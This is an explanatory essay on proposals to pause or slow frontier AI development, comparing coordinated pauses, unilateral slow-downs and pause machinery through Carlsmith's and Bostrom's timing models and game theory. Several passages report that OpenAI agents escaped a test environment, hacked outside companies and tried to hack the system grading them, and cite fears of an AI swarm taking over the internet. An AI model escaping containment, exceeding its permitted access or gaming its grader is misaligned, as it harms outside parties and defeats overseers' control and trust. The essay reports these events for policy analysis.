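# Pausing AI together, slowing down alone, and preparing to pause: three separate questions

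## Three proposals that are all called a pause

People who propose pausing AI want the companies that build the most capable AI systems, or their governments, to stop or slow that work for a time. This would allow time for safety research, legislation and public debate, which all move more slowly than the technology. The idea became widely known in 2023 and returned more strongly in 2026, when leading AI companies began to ask for some version of it themselves. Those versions differed considerably, and critics often responded to a version other than the one actually proposed.

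On June 4, 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It ends with three separate judgements, so describing Anthropic as simply for or against a pause would misrepresent its position. Favaro and Clark write that an effective slow-down of AI development would "likely be a good thing". They write that a pause by one lab alone "accomplishes much less", because it would change which company is in front without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. They also write that the world should have the option of a pause, so Anthropic would help build the systems that a credible one requires.

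### The prospect behind the report

The report is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work. If each model can build a successor that is better at building models, the supply of computing power might become the only limit on progress, and people might lose the ability to check what each new model is like. Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached this point and might never reach it, but that it could do so before most institutions are ready.

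Much of the evidence came from inside Anthropic. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, and the typical engineer was merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

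The models were weakest at judging what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong track, leaving room for improvement, and asked its models to propose a better step. Its best model beat the human choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent the previous November. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. These results support the claim that research is accelerating rapidly under human direction much better than the claim that machines are about to take over the directing.

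Anthropic's own forecast roughly matches that reading. The company describes three possible futures. In the first, which it thinks unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, which it thinks most likely, AI does most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI does all the work of developing its successors, and rare faults in a model's aims could compound from one generation to the next.

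The term "recursive self-improvement" has since been used more loosely. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it was already starting across the industry, by which he meant that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. On November 30, he said that models could not yet build their successors without people, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a partial loop and the second a closed one. A slow-down aimed at the partial loop would therefore begin now, while one aimed at the closed loop could wait.

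### Who would do what, and when

All three proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable yet. A model acquires its abilities during training, which at the frontier takes very large amounts of computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A limit on training need not affect the chatbots people already use.

In a coordinated pause, several developers or states stop or slow frontier development together, under the same conditions. The pause begins when an agreement takes effect or when a trigger occurs, meaning an event or measurement the parties agreed on beforehand. Anthropic would want several well-resourced labs in more than one country to take part, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what lifts the pause and who adjudicates.

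A unilateral slow-down is a stop or slow-down by one company or country that does not depend on what its rivals do, so it can begin immediately. OpenAI paused its own model training in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts. It made no agreement with anyone first. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes two kinds of unilateral slow-down. A developer is "burning a lead" when it is far enough ahead to spend time on safety without falling behind, and "dropping out of the race" when it accepts that it will fall behind.

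Pause machinery is the set of technical tools, legal powers, institutions and agreed rules that make a pause possible, whether or not anyone ever calls one. Governments, companies and researchers would build it in advance, without anyone having to slow down. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". Some of the work is legal. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent the labs from pausing together.

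Anthropic's June report also contains a conditional commitment, in which the company expects that it would slow or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This requires nothing of Anthropic until its rivals act, so it is not a unilateral slow-down. Without verification, nobody can tell when the condition is met.

Whether a measure counts as coordinated depends on whether one is considering companies or countries. A US law that slowed every American lab equally would be a coordinated pause among those companies but a unilateral slow-down by the United States. An American executive could welcome the law because it would stop domestic rivals from pulling ahead, while a defence official could oppose it because it would not slow Chinese labs, even if the two agreed on all the facts.

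### Stopping, slowing and pacing

The word "pause" also covers different degrees of restraint. A halt means that nobody trains models above some level. A slow-down lets training continue at a lower rate. Pacing, the most common term since the summer of 2026, means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development. Amodei says its purpose is for companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and for outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Aligning a model means making its aims match what its developers intend.

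People who want restraint disagree about how much is best. One argument for slowing down rather than pausing is that alignment research may need more advanced models to study. In a reply to the LessWrong forum post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a defender of pausing objects that hardly anyone has put serious effort into theoretical work that doesn't need such models, and that developers can lift the pause and proceed slowly if that work fails. The objection seems right up to a point, but it assumes that resuming slowly after a pause is as easy as slowing down without one.

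Amodei's position in November 2026 depends on this distinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the third. The first reason counts against a halt by democracies alone, but not against one that China verifiably joins. To oppose that kind of halt, he has to rely on the other two reasons and on doubt that anyone could get such a deal.

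Amodei takes the opposite side on slowing. He wants legislation to limit the pace of frontier AI development, and Anthropic has begun slowing down without waiting for it. The Straits Times reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

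### Eight possible positions

Each proposal raises a separate yes-or-no question. The first is whether a coordinated pause would be good. The second is whether one company or country should slow down whatever the others do. The third is whether someone should start building now what a pause would require.

The first question is whether it would be better for everyone to slow down than for everyone to carry on. The second is whether it would be better for one party to slow down while the rest continue than for everyone to carry on, and the answer depends on how far ahead that party is and how its rivals respond. A person can think that slowing down together would be much better than everyone carrying on, but that slowing down alone would be worse. The third question is whether the chance that somebody will one day need to pause justifies the cost and dangers of building the means to do it,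 so a person can support building them while hoping they are never used.

The answers to the three questions slightly affect one another. Someone who thinks a coordinated pause would do harm in every conceivable circumstance has little reason to prepare for one, unless the preparations have other uses, as some do. For example, the evaluators whom Amodei wants to embed in AI companies would report safety incidents as well as check on pacing. But the questions are still logically independent, because no combination of answers is contradictory.

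People hold several combinations of these views. Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, from March 2026, quotes the activist group PauseAI, which asks for an international pause under an enforceable treaty that China also signs. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of halting AI, and David Krueger, the keynote speaker at that season's protests, who both disavow a unilateral pause. By contrast, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that there was "zero chance" of a slow-down and that he saw no real cause for concern.

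| Coordinated pause good? | Slow down alone? | Build machinery? | What makes the position coherent | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Lone restraint helps somewhat while the coordinated kind is under construction | Amodei, on slowing |
| Yes | No | Yes | Restraint pays only if rivals share it, so the means of sharing it come first | PauseAI; Anthropic in June 2026, with "much less" in place of a flat no |
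| Yes | Yes | No | Example works better than enforcement, or enforcement needs powers too dangerous to create | – |
| Yes | No | No | Verification cannot work, or would cost more than the pause is worth | – |
| No | Yes | Yes | One developer is unusually careless and should stop while the rest go on; the machinery is insurance | – |
| No | Yes | No | As above without the insurance, or a refusal on principle to take part in the work | – |
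| No | No | Yes | Nobody should halt now, but circumstances may change | Amodei, on halting |
| No | No | No | The danger is small, or nothing can be done about it | Giansiracusa comes closest, though he did not address machinery |

A dash marks a position that none of the people named above holds. The position in the fourth row is the hardest to defend. Someone who wants a coordinated pause but opposes building the means for one needs a specific reason, most obviously doubt that compliance could be verified.

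Amodei appears twice because his answer depends on how much restraint is proposed. This is how newspapers can describe him both as calling for a slow-down and as rejecting a pause. Many other people's answers would vary in the same way if interviewers pressed them.

### From the 2023 letter to the requests of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs for an "immediate pause for at least 6 months" in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. This was a strict form of coordinated pause, in which all labs would stop at once without waiting for a trigger. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a LessWrong post that quotes the letter, says that demands for a hard stop bring to mind the labs' standard objection that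 whoever slows down alone loses. According to the post, a phased slowdown would look more like reciprocal arms control.

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the months well. Models were then too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that alignment research did poorly before researchers had capable models to study, so it may not do well while capabilities stand still. Both arguments assume that safety research needs capable models. Amodei believes that the models available in 2026 offer plenty to study and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, so the same assumption now supports slowing down.

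The 2026 requests mostly set conditions, whereas the letter had set a date. In Krueger's sequence, as Alexander quotes it, company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do the same, and finally there is an international pause. This is a coordinated pause reached through conditional commitments. In its June report, Anthropic asked for the machinery for a pause and made a conditional commitment of its own. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that also asked mainly for machinery.

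Amodei's September essay mixed all three. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, and governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states. A company can admit evaluators without waiting for others, but their presence alone doesn't slow development. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, then asks whether the industry should set its own pace. In November, Amodei added a slow-down that Anthropic had already begun, which the September essay had not included.

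### Two inferences that fail

The most common mistake is to conclude from "a coordinated pause would be good" that "this lab should stop now". This assumes that one lab stopping would achieve a worthwhile part of what everyone stopping would achieve. That may be true of a particular lab at a particular time, but it needs an argument. Carlsmith gives the main reason to doubt it, which is that whoever stays in the race will keep creating the risks that the lab dropped out to avoid.

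Opponents of a pause make the mistake when they hear every proposal as a unilateral one. Through most of Alexander's dialogue, the supporter proposes a mutually enforceable agreement with China, and the opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause while China races ahead. The supporter adds that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. That seems right about countries halting, but less so about companies slowing down, given what Anthropic did eight months later.

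Critics of the companies can make the same mistake by treating a lab's continued work as proof that its call for coordination is insincere. Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's was "a genuine call to slow down", since Amodei seemed to want to go full speed ahead. A company can keep racing without contradicting its call for a coordinated pause, but an insincere company would also keep racing, so the racing doesn't show whether the call is sincere. Better evidence would be whether the company helps build the machinery for a coordinated pause, and whether it lets outsiders verify its conduct when that is inconvenient.

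The other mistake is to infer "a pause is wanted now" from "the means should exist". Fortune (2026) made this mistake when it described Anthropic as "urging an industrywide pause", although the company had asked for the option to pause. The inference works only if the conditions for using those means already hold. PauseAI believes they do, but someone who thinks the right moment is two years away, or may never come, has just as much reason to want working verification in advance. In Alexander's dialogue, the supporter at one point retreats to this modest request, asking for a preliminary framework that both governments could use later if a warning shot changed their minds, and the opponent answers that pausing unilaterally is close to treason.

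## What a coordinated pause would gain and what it would cost

The merits of a coordinated pause are easiest to judge by assuming that every developer and every state complies, that enforcement creates no new dangers, and that the parties can end the pause when it makes sense to. No real pause would meet all these conditions, but a pause that isn't worth having under them is hardly worth having under worse ones.

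Even during an ideal pause, people would go on dying of diseases that more advanced AI might have cured, and humanity would stay exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that such AI might have reduced. But researchers would have more time to make AI safe, which would lower the chance that the systems people eventually build kill or disempower everyone. A year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance enough to outweigh the harm of waiting.

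### The price of a year

Carlsmith roughly estimates the downside of a pause. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. He also assumes a 0.1 percent chance each year of an existential catastrophe (an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) from something other than AI. That is roughly 10 percent over a century, somewhat above the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 6 percent.

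Carlsmith then assumes that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would remove both dangers completely, an assumption that favours haste. If so, a year's delay gives the average living person a 0.75 percent chance of missing the benefits, and civilisation a 0.1 percent chance. Delay is therefore worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on whose survival counts. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that reduction for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

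The exact condition is slightly more lenient. If R is the probability that launching superintelligence now ends in catastrophe, and h is the yearly background risk, waiting improves the odds of a good future as long as R falls by more than about h × (1 − R) a year. The factor (1 − R) is included because a pandemic or a war can only take away a good future that humanity would otherwise have reached. If R is 50 percent and h is 0.1 percent a year, R has to fall by more than about 0.05 percentage points a year.

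The value of a delay depends more on how fast research reduces the risk of launching AI than on how high that risk is at the start. Suppose that a year of waiting itself carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe. If launching today would carry a 50 percent risk and a year of research would reduce it only to 49.98 percent, waiting would lower humanity's chance of survival from 50 percent to 49.97 percent. If the risk today were only 5 percent, but a year of research would reduce it to 4 percent, waiting would raise the chance of survival from 95 percent to 95.9 percent, because research would reduce the risk by more than waiting adds.

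The first result holds only if someone will eventually build superintelligence. If people could live well without it indefinitely, a 50 percent risk that nobody knew how to reduce would be a strong reason never to build it. But the estimates of the probability of doom common in this debate are the wrong numbers for deciding how long to wait. In his November essay, Amodei similarly criticizes people who picture AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, when the choices of developers and governments change the odds.

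### Bostrom's timing for people now alive

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most detailed analysis of this trade. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. For them, he argues, building superintelligence resembles risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since without it they will all die within decades.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that, if superintelligence goes well, medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Compared with never launching, launching now raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97 percent. That limit depends on the assumed 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average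 life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. Safety work reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, so a 10 percent rate takes a risk of 20 percent down to 18 percent after one year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delays that would maximise the life expectancy of people now alive, of which these are a selection:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
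|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is best when the danger is great and research makes slow but real progress. A short delay is enough if research works very fast, and waiting is pointless if research achieves nothing.

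The rate of progress also determines the level of risk at which waiting should stop. That level is about 19 percent when risk falls by a tenth each year, and about 3 percent when risk halves each year. The starting risk affects only how long it takes to reach that level.

The best delay also depends on other assumptions. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, discounting future years of life at 3 percent raises the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life before it, the best delay falls to zero. The old, the sick and the poor have less time to wait or less to lose, so they should prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable.

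The weakest assumption is the death rate. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5 percent risk of death per year, which would mean 200 million deaths next year. He puts the actual number at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Carlsmith suspects that 2.5 percent is much too high, and for short delays he is right, because the model should count the people who would die during the delay. Using 0.75 percent, roughly the actual rate, in the same model lengthens the best delay in the case above from 8 months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, since today's population would age in the meantime, but the case for haste on behalf of living people is clearly less robust than it looks in the table.

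Carlsmith's larger objection is that ignoring future people is "a morally glaring omission". If the survival of civilisation is what matters, the yearly loss from waiting drops to 0.1 percent, and the best delay in the same case becomes about 29 years. This overestimates the best delay, because research could hardly keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year for so long. Carlsmith more modestly expects that an ideally coordinated world would restrain superintelligence for at least a few years, and possibly quite a bit longer.

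In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the standpoint of existing people all things considered, and that he studied it as one component of a more plausible view. His 2003 work had already shown that very long delays can be best if future people count and delay makes their existence more likely. But counting future people does not always favour waiting. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the same two kinds of risk for humanity as a whole and was surprised how easily a gamble of a few percent could be rational.

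The background risk is also uncertain. Scott Alexander, reviewing a 2023 debate in *Pause For Thought*, put the chance of extinction or severe social decline in the next century at over 50 percent if nobody builds advanced AI. That is roughly 0.7 percent a year, seven times Carlsmith's figure, though it includes outcomes much milder than extinction. A delay that cut AI risk by one percentage point a year would still be worth it. Alexander also expects these dangers to take generations to mature, so they are a weak argument against a short pause. Carlsmith worries more about existing AI helping people to make biological weapons during the pause, which would make each year of waiting more dangerous. AI tools that improved medicine or biological defences would make it less dangerous.

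### What would you do with the time?

A pause makes AI safer only if people do something useful with the time. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the question about pausing had always been "what would you do with the extra time?" In terms of the calculation above, he objects that a year's pause in 2023 would have had the full downside of a delay but barely reduced the risk, because models were too weak to teach researchers much.

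By 2026 researchers had real misbehaviour to study. In the OpenAI incident that summer, agents sacrificed themselves for the success of their group and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He therefore thinks the danger has become close at about the time studying it has become productive.

The argument is convincing for technical research but not for the other uses of a pause. Amodei counts time for public deliberation among the benefits, and legislators could have used such time in 2023. *Pause For Thought* describes David Manheim's proposal from that year for a regulator that would inspect frontier models, with a pause until it was ready. The review also supports Amodei's verdict on the open letter, reporting that nobody in the debate would defend a simple six-month pause, partly because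 most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

People also disagree about whether the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years. He does not expect that after a year or two researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. Part of the disagreement is about how low the risk should be. For example, if research halved the risk every year, two years would reduce it from 20 percent to 5 percent, but reaching 1 percent would take more than four.

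How long a pause must last also depends on what research it permits. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the work. A pause designed for this would stop developers from training more capable models but give researchers access to the strongest models that were safe to use, with enough compute to run many copies. The ban on more capable models would be hard to enforce, because safety research can also show how to build them.

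Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book, prefer to stop AI work altogether and make people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects any biological method of doing this to take more than a decade, after which the work would still depend on a small number of slow human brains. Software copies of human brains could work faster and in greater numbers, but by one 2025 estimate, fewer than 500 people were working directly on the technology. A pause that forbids AI research on alignment would therefore need to last much longer than one that permits it.

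### Pausing early or late

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built AGI (usually defined as AI that matches humans at most intellectual work) and before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors, and use it in their work.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year for the five years after that. A risk of 50 percent would fall to about 26 percent in the first 16 months, but only to about 20 percent over the following five years. The best pause in this scenario lasts 16 months. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they should often hurry to reach it and then pause before launch, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, with AGI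 ten years away by default and a starting risk of 20 percent, the best launch date comes almost nine years earlier than it otherwise would.

In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent. The label fits what Bostrom says about developing AGI better than what he says about deploying it. A more basic problem is that Bostrom assumed these rates of progress, which nobody has measured. If safety research sped up less after AGI arrived than he assumed, there would be less reason to hurry towards it.

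It is also easy to miss the right time for a late pause. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander describes a "surgical pause" just before AI becomes dangerous, and says the obvious problem is that developers might not know when that is. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by the time they want to use it. Bostrom points out that pausing too early is risky too, because people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

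If Amodei is right about the models of 2026, part of the burst of progress that Bostrom expects after AGI is already available, which weakens the case for waiting until AGI to slow down. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes using gradual limits to spread the extra time over the range of capabilities where safety work does the most good. This would avoid having to identify one right moment, although someone would still have to judge where the range begins.

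### The overhang objection

Some opponents argue that a pause would increase the danger even if everyone complied. *Pause For Thought* explains their reasoning. AI improves through better algorithms and better hardware, and a ban on large training runs would slow the algorithms only slightly and the hardware not at all. When the ban ended, every company would rush to train models using the accumulated improvements, and capabilities that would have arrived in small steps would arrive in one jump. Small steps are safer because developers can find faults in weaker systems first and society has time to adapt to each step.

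The build-up could be large. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If algorithms kept improving at that rate during a two-year pause, developers would need only an eighth as much compute for the same result when it ended, even if chips had not improved.

However, the jump would normally take AI only to about the level it would have reached without a pause, and it would get there later, after more safety research. Developers would lose the chance to study the models in between. An opponent who claims that a pause does harm overall has to show that this loss outweighs everything researchers achieve in the extra time. It could if safety research stalls without better models, so the strength of the overhang objection depends on the answer to Amodei's question.

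The overhang might also be smaller than opponents assume. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause leaves researchers with less compute for experiments. Companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, although they would still want chips to run existing models. The parties to the pause could also limit chip production.

The best reply is that the parties could lift restrictions gradually, raising the limit on training compute in steps and testing the models at each step. They could set each limit lower to account for better algorithms. This reply is strongest when everyone complies. *Pause For Thought* quotes Nora Belrose's warning that governments would come under pressure to end the pause quickly if countries outside the agreement were catching up.

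The objection is therefore strong against a halt that ends completely on a fixed date, as the one in the 2023 letter might have done, but much weaker against a pause that ends in stages. Bostrom mentions a different problem with very long pauses. Ordinary computers might eventually become powerful enough to run dangerous models, and then nobody could control who built them.

### When to end it

Some supporters want a pause to last until there is a formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement among experts. Carlsmith thinks such standards are a mistake, even in an ideal world, because each further year of waiting has downsides. Given his figure for the risk to civilisation, another year's wait would be justified if research in that time could reduce the remaining AI risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, but not if it could reduce it only to 1.95 percent.

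Nobody can measure the risk that precisely. Bostrom therefore replaces a fixed date with a rule for responding to evidence. In his model, researchers test a system repeatedly as they make it safer, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The developer launches soon if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, testing shortens the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2. In another, it lengthens the delay from 1.3 years to 3.2 but reduces the average risk at launch from 20.2 percent to 17.3 percent. The tests can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, and they would be useless if the people in charge ignored the results.

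Carlsmith would apply restraint at every stage of development instead of relying on one long pause. Before each major step, a developer would have to give a neutral body a safety case, which is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe. The body could refuse to let the step go ahead. Regulators already ask for something similar in aviation and nuclear power. The required standard could change, for example if projects outside the agreement were catching up.

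The opposite danger is that a pause never ends. In the debate that *Pause For Thought* reviews, Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. A permanent ban would give up the benefits of advanced AI, and the calculations that favour a few years' delay do not support such a ban. Before a pause begins, the parties would do well to agree on the tests for ending it, while none of them knows whose model will need approval first.

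## Why the right choice depends on what rivals do

A developer deciding whether to slow down has to guess whether its rivals will slow down too, while they make the same guess about it. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, has two simple models that might fit, and they lead to different advice.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whether or not the other informs too. So both inform, and both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best by going after the same animal as the other.

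Axios calls the AI race "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because a shared slowdown might make AI safer, while a lab or country that slowed down alone could lose to its rivals. Both points, and the labs' complaint that they can't stop alone, fit a stag hunt equally well, since a hunter who waits alone for the stag goes hungry. The games differ in what a developer would do if it knew its rivals were holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race ahead unless something changed its incentives, such as an enforceable agreement. In a stag hunt, it would hold back too, and would mainly need confidence that its rivals would do the same.

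Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show in *Against racing to AGI* that the usual case for racing also implies a prisoner's dilemma, because it treats racing as the best choice whatever the opponent does. They reject that premise, arguing that racing endangers the racer too and makes opponents more likely to race.

Carlsmith thinks the stag hunt may fit better because an AI catastrophe would kill the winner too. In a traditional arms race, a country has reason to build more weapons even if its rival stops. But a country that rushes to build superintelligence while its rival waits may only create a danger to itself that nobody else was about to create.

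Some company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, faced the question of whether he would call for a pause if all his competitors were certain to join it. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed that he would prefer that. Such answers are easy to give, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma who was sure that everyone else would pause would privately want to keep going.

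### Carlsmith's example in numbers

Carlsmith imagines a race between two countries, here called A and B. A believes that the risk of extinction is 50 percent if A builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if B does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is only 10 percent. Carlsmith does not say how much A values each surviving world, so the values here are illustrative. Extinction scores 0, a world led by A scores 1, a world led by B scores 0.5, and a shared outcome scores 0.75. If both rush, each is equally likely to be first. A's expected payoffs are then:

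| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| **A rushes** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | half of 0.5 plus half of 0.2 = 0.35 |

If B holds back, A gains 0.175 by holding back too, and if B rushes, A gains 0.15 by rushing. If B sees its own choice the same way, this is a stag hunt with two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both rush. In either, neither country gains by changing course alone.

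Let p be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will hold back. Holding back is better for A when

0.675p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.5p + 0.35(1 − p)

This simplifies to 0.175p > 0.15(1 − p), so p has to be greater than 0.15/0.325, or about 46 percent.

In the table, a joint pause is worth almost twice as much to each country as a race, and holding back alone is the worst result. Someone who accepts these numbers should therefore want a coordinated pause and oppose a unilateral one, at least when the rival is likely to rush.

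In this example, pause machinery such as inspections could make holding back the better choice for A. Suppose A is 40 percent sure that B will hold back. Rushing is then worth 0.41 to A, and holding back 0.39. If inspections gave A good reason to be 80 percent sure, holding back would be worth 0.58 and rushing 0.47. The confidence has to be justified, since a country that trusts a cheat ends up with 0.2. It also has to be mutual, because B will rush if it expects A to, even if B would have been a reliable partner. Carlsmith warns that such expectations can be self-fulfilling, because a country that takes its opponent's defection for granted will defect, which gives the opponent a reason to defect too.

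### When the stag hunt becomes something else

The result depends heavily on how much A values the shared outcome. If A values it at v, holding back against a restrained rival is worth 0.9v, which exceeds the 0.5 from rushing only if v is above about 0.56. Below that, rushing is best whatever B does.

| Value of shared outcome | Payoff if both hold back | Confidence in B that A needs | Type of game |
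|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 33% | Stag hunt |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 46% | Stag hunt |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 79% | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | No level is enough | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.35 | 0.315 | No level is enough | Both prefer a race to a joint pause |

Two American officials could therefore agree on every extinction risk and still face different games. One who thinks a future shared with China would be little better than one led by China is in a prisoner's dilemma. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In this example, restraint is rational only if both governments value the shared outcome highly enough and trust each other enough.

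Joint restraint also has to make AI much safer. With the shared outcome valued at 0.75, rushing is the better choice unless joint restraint lowers the risk of extinction below about 33 percent. A pause would not meet that threshold if researchers learned little from the extra time.

Other changes to the assumptions make restraint easier to justify. In Carlsmith's example, A believes that its own AI would be safer than B's. If B believes the reverse, at least one of them is wrong. If A instead put the risk at 50 percent whoever came first, it would need only 42 percent confidence that B would hold back, down from 46 percent. Under the original risk estimates, the threshold would fall to 32 percent if A knew that rushing would provoke B to rush, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. Carlsmith adds that a two-sided race might be more dangerous than a race with one runner. If the two-sided race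 carried a risk above about 73 percent whoever won, A should hold back even if B was certain to rush.

### Sceptics, crowds, laggards and mistakes

Some players doubt the danger. If B thinks the risk is 5 percent whatever anyone does, it values rushing alone at 0.95, and values holding back together and racing equally, at 0.71. B would therefore gain nothing from an agreement to hold back, even if A were certain to keep it. Carlsmith points out that such an actor is in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. Milder optimists can also prefer to rush. Anyone who accepts the 0.675 for joint restraint but puts the risk of rushing alone below 32.5 percent should rush past a restrained rival. Better inspections would not change that choice, although new evidence of danger might.

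The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will pause. Suppose that one rival rushing ahead is enough to ruin a pause, that rivals decide independently, and that the payoffs stay the same. A developer with two rivals then needs to be 68 percent sure that each will pause, and one with five rivals needs to be 86 percent sure of each. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls a related problem the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. A national law reduces the problem by making several companies' decisions depend on one government.

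The choice also depends on who is ahead. If A had an 80 percent chance of winning a race, it would need to be 58 percent sure that B would hold back before doing so itself. If A had only a 20 percent chance, 26 percent would be enough, so on these numbers the laggard should be more willing to pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the opposite among human players, who chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also reacted to their opponent's last move. Unsafe development in that game offered a way to catch up, and a real laggard might likewise fear that a pause would keep it in second place. If that fear lowered the value it placed on the shared outcome below 0.56, it would rush whatever the leader did.

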